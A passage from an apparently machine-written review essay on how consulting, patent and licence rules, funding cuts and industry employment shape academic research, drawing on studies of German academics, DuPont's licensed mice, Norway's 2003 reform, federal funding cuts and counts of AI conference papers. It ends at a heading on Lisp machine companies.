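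The consultants spent an average of 12 percent of their working time consulting. They spent about 47 percent on research, compared with 57 percent for the others, but only slightly less on teaching and the same share on administration. Consulting therefore seems to replace research more than other duties. But these are shares of working time, so a consultant who works longer hours may do as much research as her colleagues.

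About 18 percent of the sample published nothing in the five years after the survey, which the study counts as leaving academic research. Researchers who spent more time advising private companies were more likely to publish nothing in that period.

| Share of working time spent on private consulting | Estimated chance of publishing nothing for five years |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 8.9 percent |
| 15 percent | 11.1 percent |
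| 20 percent | 12.1 percent |
| 30 percent | 13.5 percent |

If academics increased their consulting from 5 to 15 percent of working time, about 22 more in every thousand would stop publishing. Public-sector consulting had no clear average effect, but the chance of stopping rose substantially among those who spent between 20 and 50 percent of their time on it. Twenty percent is one day a week, the usual limit at American universities.

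Junior researchers without a doctorate were the most likely to stop publishing. Those who consulted for 40 percent of their time had an estimated 80 percent chance of publishing nothing. That estimate must depend on very few people, since the sample had fewer than a hundred junior researchers. Many of them may also have already planned to leave academia and taken on consulting to meet future employers, in which case the decision to leave led to the consulting.

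Academics who continued to publish produced about as many papers whether or not they consulted. However, each additional 10 percentage points of working time spent on public-sector consulting was associated with about 13 percent fewer citations per paper, after adjustment for field. The decline appeared steepest at low levels of consulting. The estimated average was 11.5 citations per paper for academics who did no public-sector consulting and 9.9 for those who spent 5 percent of their working time on it. Private consulting had no clear effect on citations overall.

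Fudickar and colleagues suggest that advising public bodies leads to reviews and commissioned reports, which other academics have little reason to cite. An expert on traffic modelling who advises a German city may also write papers about that city's roads. Those papers would be less useful to researchers elsewhere, but not necessarily easier to write or less original. The fall in citations may therefore reflect a move towards local questions, but without information on what the papers were about, this is a guess.

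The consultants already differed from their colleagues before the survey, having published more papers but received fewer citations. To correct for selection, the study first estimated who was likely to consult, partly from three factors that should affect consulting but not directly affect publications: the share of knowledge-intensive jobs in the region, experience of founding a firm, and recent transfers of technology to industry. Statistical tests supported this assumption, but the Imperial study gives some reason to doubt it for founding experience, because founders there received more citations than comparable colleagues.

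Earlier studies suggest that the amount of consulting matters. Fudickar and colleagues summarise American studies from 1989 and 1995 in which academics who spent a little or a moderate amount of time consulting for industry published slightly more than those who did none, while heavy consultants published less. Those studies did not correct for selection. In Spain, Rentocchini and colleagues (2014) found a fall in publications, mainly among academics who earned very large amounts from consulting. The fall appeared in science and engineering, but not in medicine or the social sciences.

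The Spanish study measured consulting income that passed through the university, while the German one measured time spent consulting. An eminent professor can earn a large fee in a few days, and other academics advise public bodies for free, so the two measures can rank the same people differently. D'Este, Rentocchini and colleagues examined 2,603 academics at five Spanish universities and found that those with more research funding obtained more consulting work. Unless a comparison of consultants with other academics accounts for funding, some of the benefits of a well-funded laboratory would appear to come from consulting.

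### The missing evidence on topics

These consulting studies count papers, citations and people who stop publishing, but they do not record what the papers are about. A stable number of papers is consistent both with the claim that short contracts make research less ambitious and with the opposite claim that clients give researchers better problems, so both claims remain largely untested.

The closest evidence on topic choice is *Scientist's Industry Engagement and the Research Agenda* (Blandinières and Pellens, 2021), a survey of scientists in Germany. It found that those who engaged more with industry were more likely to take commercial considerations into account when choosing a topic, which agrees with the American survey by Blumenthal and colleagues. The German survey covers industry engagement in general, so it cannot show whether a few days of consulting have the same effect as a long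 research contract. Scientists who take commercial considerations into account also do not necessarily choose less ambitious topics.

Researchers could test the claim with existing methods. They could compare the scores that Azoulay and colleagues calculated from paper titles, or the new journal categories in the Imperial study, before and after a first consulting contract. They would need the dates of contracts, which universities often do not have for privately arranged work, and a record of the type of consulting. Averaging over all three types could mask a strong effect of research-driven consulting with the much weaker effects of the other two.

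AI companies now pay academics by the hour or by the task to write test questions and training data for their models, work that the consulting studies are too old to cover. Most of it resembles opportunity-driven consulting, since the academic supplies knowledge she already has, and a question with a checkable answer has usually been solved already. Half a day a week would take up about 10 percent of her working time. In the German study, an increase of that size went with the rise from 8.9 to 11.1 percent, but nobody in that study did this kind of work.

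Being paid to spend her evenings looking for questions that a model cannot answer could still affect a mathematician's choice of problems more than the task suggests. She learns where the model fails, and may decide to study those failures or to avoid problems that it will soon solve. In either case, what she learned would have influenced her more than the fee did.

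## Changes in patent and ownership rules as natural experiments

Researchers decide whether to patent, found a company or consult, so career records always leave some doubt about whether the commercial work or the interest in commercial problems came first. A rule change by a government or patent owner removes much of that doubt, because it applies to a whole group at once, whether or not its members were already interested in business, and none of them chose the date.

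When a new rule affects one group but not a similar one, economists call it a natural experiment. They usually compare the changes in the two groups over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose papers using one research tool rise from 10 to 15 a year after its owner relaxes the licence, while papers using a similar tool that was always freely available rise from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is three papers a year. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend under the old rule. Economists can check whether they did so before the change, but cannot observe what would have happened afterwards without it.

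### The licence on DuPont's mice

Medical researchers study many diseases in genetically altered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) examines what happened when the owner of two patented methods for making such mice gave up most of its control over academic users.

The chemical company DuPont held the rights to both methods. One, developed at Harvard with some funding from DuPont, produced "Oncomice", which are prone to cancer. The other, Cre-lox, came from DuPont's own laboratories and switches genes off in a chosen tissue. Academics needed a licence to use either kind of mouse. The licence required them to report their progress to DuPont every year, limited how freely they could share mice with colleagues, and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any product their research led to.

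Few universities signed DuPont's licence. From 1992 a researcher without one could get Oncomice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse breeder in Maine that defied DuPont, but risked a lawsuit. Cre-lox mice were harder to find. Colleagues who had made a Cre-lox mouse often wanted to be co-authors in return for sharing it, and making a new one took at least 18 months.

In July 1998 the National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to let academics use Cre-lox mice under a free, one-page agreement that gave DuPont no claim on later products. A similar agreement for Oncomice followed a year later. A third kind, Knock-out mice, makes a good comparison because the terms for using them did not change. The University of Utah had patented the method but never enforced the patent against researchers.

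Scientists announce a new mouse in an article, which later users normally cite. Murray and colleagues collected 2,171 such articles from 1987 to 1998, with all their citations up to 2006. Of these, 130 described Oncomice or Cre-lox mice, and nearly all the rest described Knock-out mice. The table gives the 2009 draft's estimates of how citations to the articles on DuPont mice changed relative to the others, allowing about two years for the agreements to affect publications.

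| What the study counted each year | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| All papers citing the mouse | up 30 percent |
| Senior authors who had not cited it before | up 38 percent |
| Senior authors who had cited it before | no clear change |
| Topic keywords new to the mouse | up 26 percent |
| Topic keywords already linked to it | no clear change |
| Journals new to the mouse | up 38 percent |
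| Journals that had already cited it | up 20 percent |

The effect also grew, from an 18 percent rise in new keywords in the first three years after the initial period to a 41 percent rise after that, so it was more than a brief rush to try newly available mice. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) compares mice first described between 1992 and 1994. New keywords for the Knock-out mice kept declining as the research matured, while those for the DuPont mice increased after 1999.

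An indexing service assigned the keywords, so authors could not make their work look new by relabelling it. Use of new keywords increased, but use of old ones did not. Both should have increased if the extra papers had covered the usual mix of topics, so this suggests that the newcomers mostly used the mice in subjects where nobody had used them before.

These subjects had not been studied with the mouse before, but the researchers were not always new to them. A diabetes specialist who starts to use a Cre-lox mouse counts as a new author and adds new keywords, even if she has studied diabetes for years. The result is therefore good evidence that licence terms affect which problems people tackle with a given tool, but weaker evidence that anyone changed fields.

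Some of the newcomers may also have switched from Knock-out mice to DuPont's. That would hardly distort the comparison, because the extra citations come to only about 1 percent of those that Knock-out mice received. But it means that research on mice as a whole may have grown by much less than 30 percent. Murray and colleagues think that before the agreements, researchers put off by the licence did other projects instead of waiting. If so, DuPont's terms influenced which problems researchers chose even where they did not reduce the amount of research.

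### Fundamental and applied work with the mice

The Cre-lox agreement gave many researchers access to the mice for the first time. Citations in basic research journals then rose by 120 percent, while those in applied journals did not change. Researchers could already get Oncomice, so the Oncomouse agreement mainly removed DuPont's claim on future products, which matters most to people close to developing a product. After that agreement, citations in applied journals rose by 57 percent and those in basic journals showed no clear change.

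So restricting access seems to hold back basic research, and claims on later income seem to hold back applied research. But the Cre-lox estimate depends on only 28 mice, and the study counted multidisciplinary journals as basic.

This seems to conflict with the survey by Walsh and colleagues, in which no academic had stopped a project in the previous two years because of somebody else's patent. But that survey came after the agreements, and its respondents mostly ignored patents. They had more trouble getting materials from other people, and a patented mouse is one such material. A survey also can't easily detect projects that researchers never thought of because they couldn't get the mouse.

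Defenders of strict licences usually argue that without them there would be fewer inventions to share. The published version, *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. That is reassuring about new mice made with existing methods, but it does not settle whether a company would pay to develop a new tool like Cre-lox if it expected to lose control of it.

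In the mouse study, DuPont's commercial interest changed the work of academics who had no patents and earned nothing from the mice. A study that uses career records to compare patenters with their colleagues would miss this effect, and might put the affected researchers in its comparison group.

### Restricted models, data and code

AI research has close counterparts to the three kinds of mice. A model is like a Knock-out mouse if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, under a permissive licence. It is more like an Oncomouse if researchers can download the weights but the licence limits what they may do with the results. A model that outsiders can use only through the developer's own service resembles a Cre-lox mouse before 1998. Some AI companies also forbid customers to train competing models on the output. Like DuPont's claim on later products, this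 restricts what a researcher can do after the experiment.

The type of access researchers have to a model affects what they study. Anyone who can send questions to a closed model can study its answers, but studying the calculations inside it requires the weights. If more of the best models became closed, researchers would probably do more work on behaviour and less on internal mechanisms, regardless of which interested them more. Similarly, a game studio that releases its source code or records of play only for approved projects influences which questions outside researchers can study.

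The size of the effect could be quite different in computing. Weights and datasets cost almost nothing to copy, so newcomers can start as soon as the owner relaxes the terms. A university laboratory that was refused a mouse could make its own in 18 months, but it could not make its own leading AI model. However, models go out of date quickly. The mouse agreements had their largest effect after several years, and by then few people would still want to build on the same model. A company that opens an old model may be too late to affect what anyone studies.

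Economists could repeat the mouse study whenever a company loosens the licence on an existing model and the terms of a similar model stay the same. They would have to check the text of each paper that cites the model to see whether the researchers experimented on it, because AI researchers often cite a model that they only mention or compare with their own.

### Norway's professors lose their inventions

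Unlike the mouse agreements, which changed what other people could do with an invention, a reform in Norway changed what inventors could earn. Until 2003, Norwegian professors had full rights to their inventions, a rule called the "professor's privilege". The reform gave universities most of the rights, as is usual in the United States.

Hvide and Jones (2018) measured the effect using records of Norwegian workers, firms and patents. The rates at which university researchers founded companies and took out patents both fell by about 50 percent, and the quality of their start-ups and patents declined.

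Hvide and Jones, writing in Research Professional News, name the large cut in researchers' income rights as perhaps the most likely cause. Professors also lost control over who would develop their inventions and had to deal with a university that now owned most of the rights. A professor who could once have agreed terms with a company in a few weeks might have given up because of the delay, even if she did not care much about the money.

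Surveys in other countries found that few researchers give commercial potential much weight when they choose projects. This is compatible with academic patenting and company formation falling by half in Norway, because only a small minority of academics patent or found companies in any year. That minority may respond strongly to income while most of their colleagues hardly notice the rules.

Norway's figures are much less informative about the direction of research, because patents and companies come at the end of a project. Their numbers would fall equally whether professors stopped working on problems with commercial value or did the same research and left the results unpatented. The MIT engineers who said they decided about patents only after doing the research would have kept the same research problems. Scoring the titles of Norwegian professors' papers from before and after 2003, as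 Azoulay and colleagues did for American life scientists, would help to distinguish the two responses.

The decline in quality in Norway is more puzzling, because Banal-Estañol and Macho-Stadler's model predicts the opposite. In the model, a researcher with a smaller share becomes more selective. With the numbers from the earlier example, a professor who keeps all the commercial value develops the best 62 percent of her ideas, and one who keeps a third develops the best 49 percent. A professor with a smaller share should therefore bring fewer inventions to market, but better ones on average.

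Researchers may have turned to safer projects, which produce fewer excellent ideas. This would fit the model, in which commercial rewards favour risky projects. But they may instead have put less work into developing each invention, or those with the best inventions may have been the most reluctant to share the proceeds. Data on the quality of patents and companies can't distinguish between these explanations.

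Some American universities let staff keep the copyright in their software, which puts computer scientists there in roughly the position of Norwegian professors under the old rule, before 2003. They have a stronger personal incentive to commercialise their work than biologists at the same university who have to hand over patentable molecules.

### When public money falls

In 2004 the US government cut the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) studies what researchers produce after federal cuts of about this size. Such a cut may push researchers towards sponsors who want to own the results, even though it does not change anyone's right to income from an invention.

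The study used records of everyone paid from research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. It identified 61 federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in one year and later recovered. It compared about 1,300 researchers who had relied on these programmes with 16,700 whose programmes had no such cut. Because the funding recovered, the cuts were probably not caused by a field running out of good ideas. Companies' patenting in the same areas did not change, which also suggests that the technology had not become less promising.

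| Outcome for the affected researchers | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Federal funding | down 28 percent |
| Funding from all sources | down 14 percent |
| Private funding, in fields that usually attract it | up 29 percent |
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech company | down about 80 percent |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | roughly doubled |
| Publications | down 15 percent |
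| Publications classed as basic | down 26 percent |
| Publications that a patent later cited | up 29 percent |

The number of applied publications hardly changed, so the researchers' published work became more applied mainly because they did less basic research. The comparison follows the same people over time, so it is fairly strong evidence that losing public money affects the direction of research. The number of highly cited papers fell by about 19 percent and the number of less cited ones by about 12 percent, so the lost work was, if anything, better than average.

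Babina and colleagues favour an explanation based on the contracts that come with private money. In one contract they examined, a company that funded research at NYU's medical school owned all the results and could keep them confidential. Federal grants usually leave the university and its researchers free to use what they find. A researcher whose sponsor owns her results can publish less and cannot found a company on them, while the sponsor has a strong incentive to patent them. A shortage of money alone would explain fewer papers but not more patents, and a move to applied topics alone should have led researchers to found more companies.

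Some of the evidence fits this account well. Among patents owned by companies, more than 40 percent belonged to a company that had funded the research, against 1.6 percent expected by chance. But the study's estimates imply that only about one in eight of the additional patents had a company as an owner. Sponsors can license patents that a university owns, so their terms may have mattered in other cases too. Researchers who had lost their grants may also have patented more to attract a sponsor or find a job in industry.

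Babina and colleagues also describe the additional patents as lower in quality, because most received few citations. About two-thirds were in the less cited group, but so were about two-thirds of all patents in the sample. By this measure the additional patents were about as good as usual, so they are poor evidence that researchers had become less ambitious.

Patents and start-ups are rare as well. At the sample's average rates, a group of 1,300 researchers would include about three inventors and three founders in a year. The changes are too large to attribute easily to chance, but their exact size depends on a few people.

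Funding cuts also affect who stays in research. Affected researchers became about 30 percent less likely to work at a university, and the loss of start-ups came mostly from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. *Retreating from Science*, co-written by Daniel Gross, describes a similar pattern after American military funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds in the 1970s. Young scientists who had depended on that funding were more likely than their peers to leave universities, many of them for industry, and some became more likely to patent. In the long run, science-based innovation declined in the affected technologies. A funding cut can therefore change a field's direction even if no individual changes topic. Departures may have a larger effect than changes of topic, since Babina and colleagues cite two studies in the health sciences in which researchers' topics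 responded rather little to funding or market opportunities.

For computer science, the results on patents and start-ups are more useful than those on publications. The study counted only papers in PubMed, a biomedical database, and classed them as basic or applied by their use of clinical terms, so it would have missed almost everything that computer scientists published after the 2004 cut. Google's history shows how funding terms can affect whether computing researchers are able to commercialize their work. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed its search algorithm as doctoral students at Stanford, partly on a federal grant for digital libraries. The government claimed no rights that would have stopped them from building a company on the algorithm, whereas a corporate sponsor might have kept it for itself.

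## What counts of AI papers show about industry ties and topics

Biomedical databases barely cover AI research, so several teams have collected AI papers directly and compared those with industry ties to those without. They measure three kinds of tie: an author works for a company, a company paid for the research, or a researcher moved from a university to a company.

None of the studies that look at topics records who owns a patent, holds shares or consults. Suppose a professor advises a start-up for a fee, owns 2 percent of it, and writes a paper with a student who has just joined Microsoft. A count by employer treats this as an industry paper only because of the student's job. If the student had stayed at the university, the paper would count as purely academic, despite the professor's fee and shares. The counts therefore reflect the influence of industry in general, and a researcher's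 own chance of profit is only one part of that.

### Papers that acknowledge company money

Most counts, including a well-known one of language-processing papers, rely on the employer printed under an author's name. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) instead used the names of funders, which the publication database Scopus extracts from papers' acknowledgments. They checked by hand every funder that appeared at least ten times, and classed it as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. For rarer names, they used software to find close matches with the companies already on the list. This produced 3,136 names of company funders. "Big Tech" in the title therefore covers companies of any size that funded a paper.

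The sample contains 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences, two each in general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing and web search. Companies funded 0.6 percent of the papers from 1998, 4 percent from 2016, 11 percent from 2020 and 9 percent from 2022. Some companies had begun to release important work outside conferences, as Meta did with its Llama language model, so the fall after 2020 does not necessarily mean that companies lost interest.

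These percentages are probably too low. Authors sometimes forget to name a sponsor, and free computing time or data may not appear as funding. An employee has little reason to list her salary as funding, so a paper written entirely inside a company may well count as having no funder. If so, the unfunded group includes some of the most commercial research in the sample, which makes the comparisons in the table less reliable.

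| Measure, 2018 to 2022 | Company funding | Public or non-profit funding | No funder named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| h5-index | 570 | 893 | 380 |
| h5-index divided by number of papers | 12 percent | 4 percent | 2 percent |
| References to the group's ten most-cited fields | 77 percent | 75 percent | 72 percent |
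| Mean age of the works cited | 4.8 years | 4.9 years | just over 5 years |

The typical company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the typical publicly funded one. Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 and 2 percent in the other groups. The 12 percent figure is less reliable because it is the group's h5-index (570) divided by its number of papers (4,801), which favours small groups. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from the five years had at least 570 citations each. Ten papers with five citations each have an index of 5, which is 50 percent of the papers, but twenty such papers have the same index, which is only 25 percent of them.

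Funding type also explains less than 2 percent of the variation in citations between papers. The correlation between the two was 0.133, and the share of variation explained is the square of that number, not the 13.3 percent the paper reports.

A new measure, the Citation Preference Ratio, divides a group's share of the citations made by AI papers by its share of all papers. If company-funded papers made up 10 percent of the total and received 15 percent of the citations, their ratio would be 1.5. Their actual ratio had risen above 1 by 2021. Unfunded papers had a higher ratio until 2022, which is hard to reconcile with their median of 10 citations.

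To measure insularity, the study took the share of references in company-funded papers that went to other company-funded papers and subtracted the average share across all three groups. The difference was 2 percentage points, so company-funded papers cited each other more than average, but publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own group even more. The title's claim of "greater insularity" is therefore misleading. The finding is better evidence that researchers cite people in similar circumstances than that companies have created an echo chamber.

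Company-funded papers cited slightly newer work than other papers did. The average age of their references at publication was about seven weeks less than for publicly funded papers and about three months less than for unfunded papers. Language processing made up 31 percent of the company-funded papers and changed very fast in those years, so the choice of subfield could explain a gap of this size.

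This study's closest measure of research direction is the fields that papers cite. Company-funded papers cited linguistics more often, and publicly funded ones leaned more towards theory. These differences were also modest. A sponsor may have persuaded a researcher to take up a problem in language processing, or chosen a researcher already working on one, and the paper's funding acknowledgment would be the same either way.

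### Whether AI research became narrower

Companies' role in AI research looks larger when papers are counted by employer than when they are counted by funder. In 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in *Science* that industry had come to dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, the three main ingredients of modern AI, according to MIT IDE's summary, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020, and industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) puts the industry share of AI conference papers at over 45 percent.

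Those figures do not show what the papers were about. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) examined the topics of papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, the main preprint server for the field. They ran the abstracts through a topic model, an algorithm which groups words that tend to occur together. After they removed generic topics, more than 550 remained, including medical scans, advertising clicks and automated proofs.

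They then measured the field's diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly papers are spread over topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are, regardless of how many papers each has. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, then adds up the results.

Suppose half of a field's papers are on image recognition and half on language, and the distance between these topics is 0.4. The index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.10. If the second half were instead on symbolic logic, which is 0.9 from image recognition, the balance would be the same but the index would rise to about 0.23. If logic then shrank to 2 percent of the papers, the field would be much narrower and the index would fall to about 0.02, but the Weitzman measure would not change because both topics would still be present.

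Two measures of diversity, balance and the Rao-Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. A third, the Weitzman measure, levelled off earlier. By 2020, AI research had stopped becoming more diverse, but there were only hints of a decline. Companies were expanding their AI research while diversity rose after 2012, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that company involvement simply narrows a field.

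Papers with a company author were less diverse as a group than papers without one. This held for every measure of diversity in random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. The company papers focused on language, vision, recommendation systems, advertising and hardware for training neural networks. They also covered reinforcement learning relatively more often, in which a program learns by trial and error, often by playing games. Papers without a company author more often covered health, epidemics, law, ethics and older techniques outside deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that became dominant in the 2010s.

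The evidence is weaker when comparing organisations rather than papers. Klinger and colleagues looked at 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each and adjusted for the number of papers. Companies covered a narrower range of topics in most of the 18 calculations, but the difference was statistically clear in only five. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Being a company therefore seems to matter less than the comparison of papers suggests. The elite American universities also collaborated most with companies, so their narrowness could come from industry's influence or from something they share with companies, such as money.

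Companies may also affect the field because other researchers read their papers. Company papers averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for the rest. Adjusted for the year and the number of institutions involved, they received about 2.5 times as many citations as other papers. Adjusting for topic as well reduced this to about 2.1 times, so popular topics explain only a small part of the lead. But researchers often cite a paper only because they used a tool or compared results, which they can do without changing their own research problem. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that they "tacitly assume" companies shape the field, and call their analysis descriptive.

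### Which safety questions companies study

All of those papers predate ChatGPT. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to March 2025, with a narrower focus on safety and reliability research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They then used keywords and a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they divided each one among its authors' institutions, so a four-author paper with two authors from OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

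Companies devoted 16 percent of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent for universities. They concentrated on testing and alignment (making a model behave as its developers and users intend). Universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies study the model in the laboratory and neglect what happens once people use it. In a separate keyword search for high-risk uses and behaviours, 4 percent of company papers matched, compared with 6 percent of university papers.

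That gap is smaller than one might expect from the argument. At the universities' rate, the five companies would have published about 93 such papers in five years instead of 67. The total also combines opposite patterns. The table gives the study's counts per thousand papers because the universities published more than twice as many papers overall.

| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
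|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 8 | 16 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their size, companies published about twice as much as universities on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but much less on misinformation and medicine. This pattern fits a commercial motive better than the overall gap does. Customers notice when a model makes things up, so fixing the problem helps to sell the product, whereas much of the harm from misinformation falls on people who are not customers. However, several rows are based on fewer than ten company papers, and the search would miss papers that used other terms for these subjects.

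Companies can see how millions of people use their models, and university researchers mostly cannot. Access to data alone should therefore have led companies to publish more on misuse and medical settings, but they published little. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies avoid findings that could hurt sales or be used against them in court. Another explanation they give is that much alignment research grew out of a concern that advanced AI could threaten humanity, and researchers with that concern would study the model itself wherever they worked. The study does not test either explanation.

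The count by Strauss and colleagues also covers only published papers, not all research. It leaves out system cards, the safety reports that companies issue with new models, and internal studies, which outsiders can't count. Google DeepMind's output of public papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it had become more protective of its results. A company that studies how its chatbot affects lonely users but keeps the report internal has worked on the problem, even though other researchers can't benefit from the findings.

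### Researchers who move to industry

A better test is to follow the same people from a university to a company, since their talent and early interests are the same before and after the move. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2025) does this with OpenAlex, an open database of publications. Young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to leave, mostly for large technology firms. Sanders and Schneier's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which top-cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

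After researchers moved to companies, their papers tended to be less novel and to have less impact. Novelty is one form of ambition, so this is the most direct evidence from AI that working for a company makes published research less ambitious. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues had already studied these moves in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021). According to Miserocchi and colleagues, that earlier study found that movers' citations rose only temporarily.

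Part of the decline might have happened anyway. Companies tend to hire people who have just written an outstanding paper, and most people's next few papers are less outstanding than their best one. If the novelty of a researcher's papers varies purely by luck and Google makes her an offer after her luckiest year, her next papers will probably be less novel whether or not she accepts. Only a comparison with equally successful colleagues who stayed at universities can separate this from an effect of the company.

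Publications are also only a small part of the work of researchers who leave academia. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment and earnings records. Those who left academia for good then wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year than similar people who changed jobs within academia, and received 530 percent more patents. The patent increase was from a low base, since the chance of patenting rose by only 6 percentage points. In 2019, 68 percent of AI researchers worked in industry, but industry produced only 32 percent of AI papers.

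Paper counts are therefore least informative about the researchers whose incentives have changed most. If a company publishes a routine improvement and keeps a new method secret, its researchers will look less ambitious than they are. They could also look more ambitious than they are, since a company might let them publish speculative work and keep back anything close to a product. The patents show that movers' results became more proprietary, but Akcigit and colleagues did not classify the patents or the papers by how fundamental they were.

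Their employment records also come closer than any others to measuring outside income. From about 2017, a growing share of AI academics' earnings came from second jobs. The records can track a professor's salary every quarter, but they leave out contractors' pay. American consultants are usually paid as contractors, so the records miss most academic consulting.

Miserocchi and colleagues offer the best evidence on how topics change. They matched about 150,000 computer scientists who had published at major conferences to their online career profiles, then compared those who joined six large companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) with those who took tenure-track university posts. Five years after the move, the company group's output had fallen by 57 percent relative to the university group's, with drops of 46 percent in AI papers and 65 percent in papers in other areas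 of computer science.

The movers' mix of papers therefore shifted towards AI, even though they published less in both AI and other areas. A researcher who would otherwise have written four papers in AI and four in databases would write about 2.2 and 1.4 after moving, which raises the AI share from 50 to about 61 percent. Among the most cited tenth of papers, the movers' output rose in AI, the subject their employers cared about most, and fell in other areas.

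But the movers had been writing more and more papers before they left, especially in AI. They may already have been turning to AI for scientific reasons, and companies then hired them for it. Or they may have chosen AI because they hoped for a job at one of these companies. If so, an estimate that counts only changes after the move misses part of the effect. The estimates for patents may have the same problem.

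The study also used submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that publishes review scores and rejected papers. Among papers with middling scores, acceptance depends partly on luck. The team reweighted the rejected authors to match the accepted ones on scores, demographics and job history, a method closely related to inverse probability weighting. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. Everyone in this comparison had written an AI paper, so it does not show that companies reward choosing AI over other topics. However, each additional AI paper written before graduation was associated with a 7 percent higher chance of joining one of the six companies, while papers in other areas were better predictors of a university job.

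Departures also change the public literature, even if nobody who stays at a university changes topic. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that it loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,980 papers in other areas of computer science each year because researchers choose the six companies over universities. They treat these totals with caution, since the movers' output might have risen or fallen anyway. If the estimate is roughly right, the other areas lose nearly twice as many papers as AI does.

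### Other explanations for the differences

Industry papers differ from academic ones in topic. Companies could have caused that difference, but it could also have existed before they got involved, or the two could have a common cause. Some academics told Berman and colleagues in interviews that they had adjusted their agendas to suit industry, so companies do influence some choices of topic. How much of the overall difference this influence explains depends on the strength of three other explanations.

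Access to computing power is the hardest explanation to dismiss. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities both increased their presence at the major AI conferences after deep learning took off in 2012. Universities have no search engine or advertising business to improve, so both groups may have gained because they could afford the computers. The narrow research profiles of MIT and Stanford fit the same explanation.

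None of these studies rules out differences in computing power as an explanation, because none compares company researchers with academics who had the same computing power. But such differences are a poor explanation for the gap in misinformation research that Strauss and colleagues found. Training a large model takes thousands of processors, while a study of how a chatbot spreads false rumours may need little more than a subscription and some volunteers. Computing power can also give companies influence over research topics. A professor who cannot afford to train a model may accept free time on a company's machines and choose a project that suits those machines, without earning anything herself.

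Another possibility is that companies hire people who already work on the topics they want. Miserocchi and colleagues show that this happens, but because they follow individuals, they also show that the mix of a person's papers changed after the move. A lasting preference for AI cannot explain that change. A preference that was already growing could explain it, and so could a company that approves AI papers for publication more readily than other papers. Klinger and colleagues, Gnewuch and colleagues, and Strauss and colleagues compare papers and do not follow people, so hiring and sponsorship of like-minded researchers could still fully explain the differences they report.

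Finally, companies and academics may both have moved to deep learning because it worked. Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic, so this can't fully explain why company papers receive more citations, but it could still explain why companies chose those topics. It looks more convincing now than it did in 2020, since nearly all leading AI systems use deep learning, and academics who cared only about science would have had good reason to take it up. The order of events also supports it, because AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in 2012, came out of Geoffrey Hinton's university laboratory the year before Google bought the laboratory's start-up. But much of deep learning's later progress depended on chips, data and salaries that companies paid for. Symbolic methods never received investment on that scale, so their slower progress is not a fair measure of how productive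 they could have been.

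## Case histories from AI research

Counts of papers show that company research covers different topics from university research, but seldom show why. A case history follows the people who made the decisions, so it can show a mechanism at work by recording who offered money, which problems researchers dropped, and what they did instead. It can't show how common the mechanism is. People mostly retell dramatic cases, and they often have a reputation to defend or an old quarrel to pursue.

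### The Lisp machine companies

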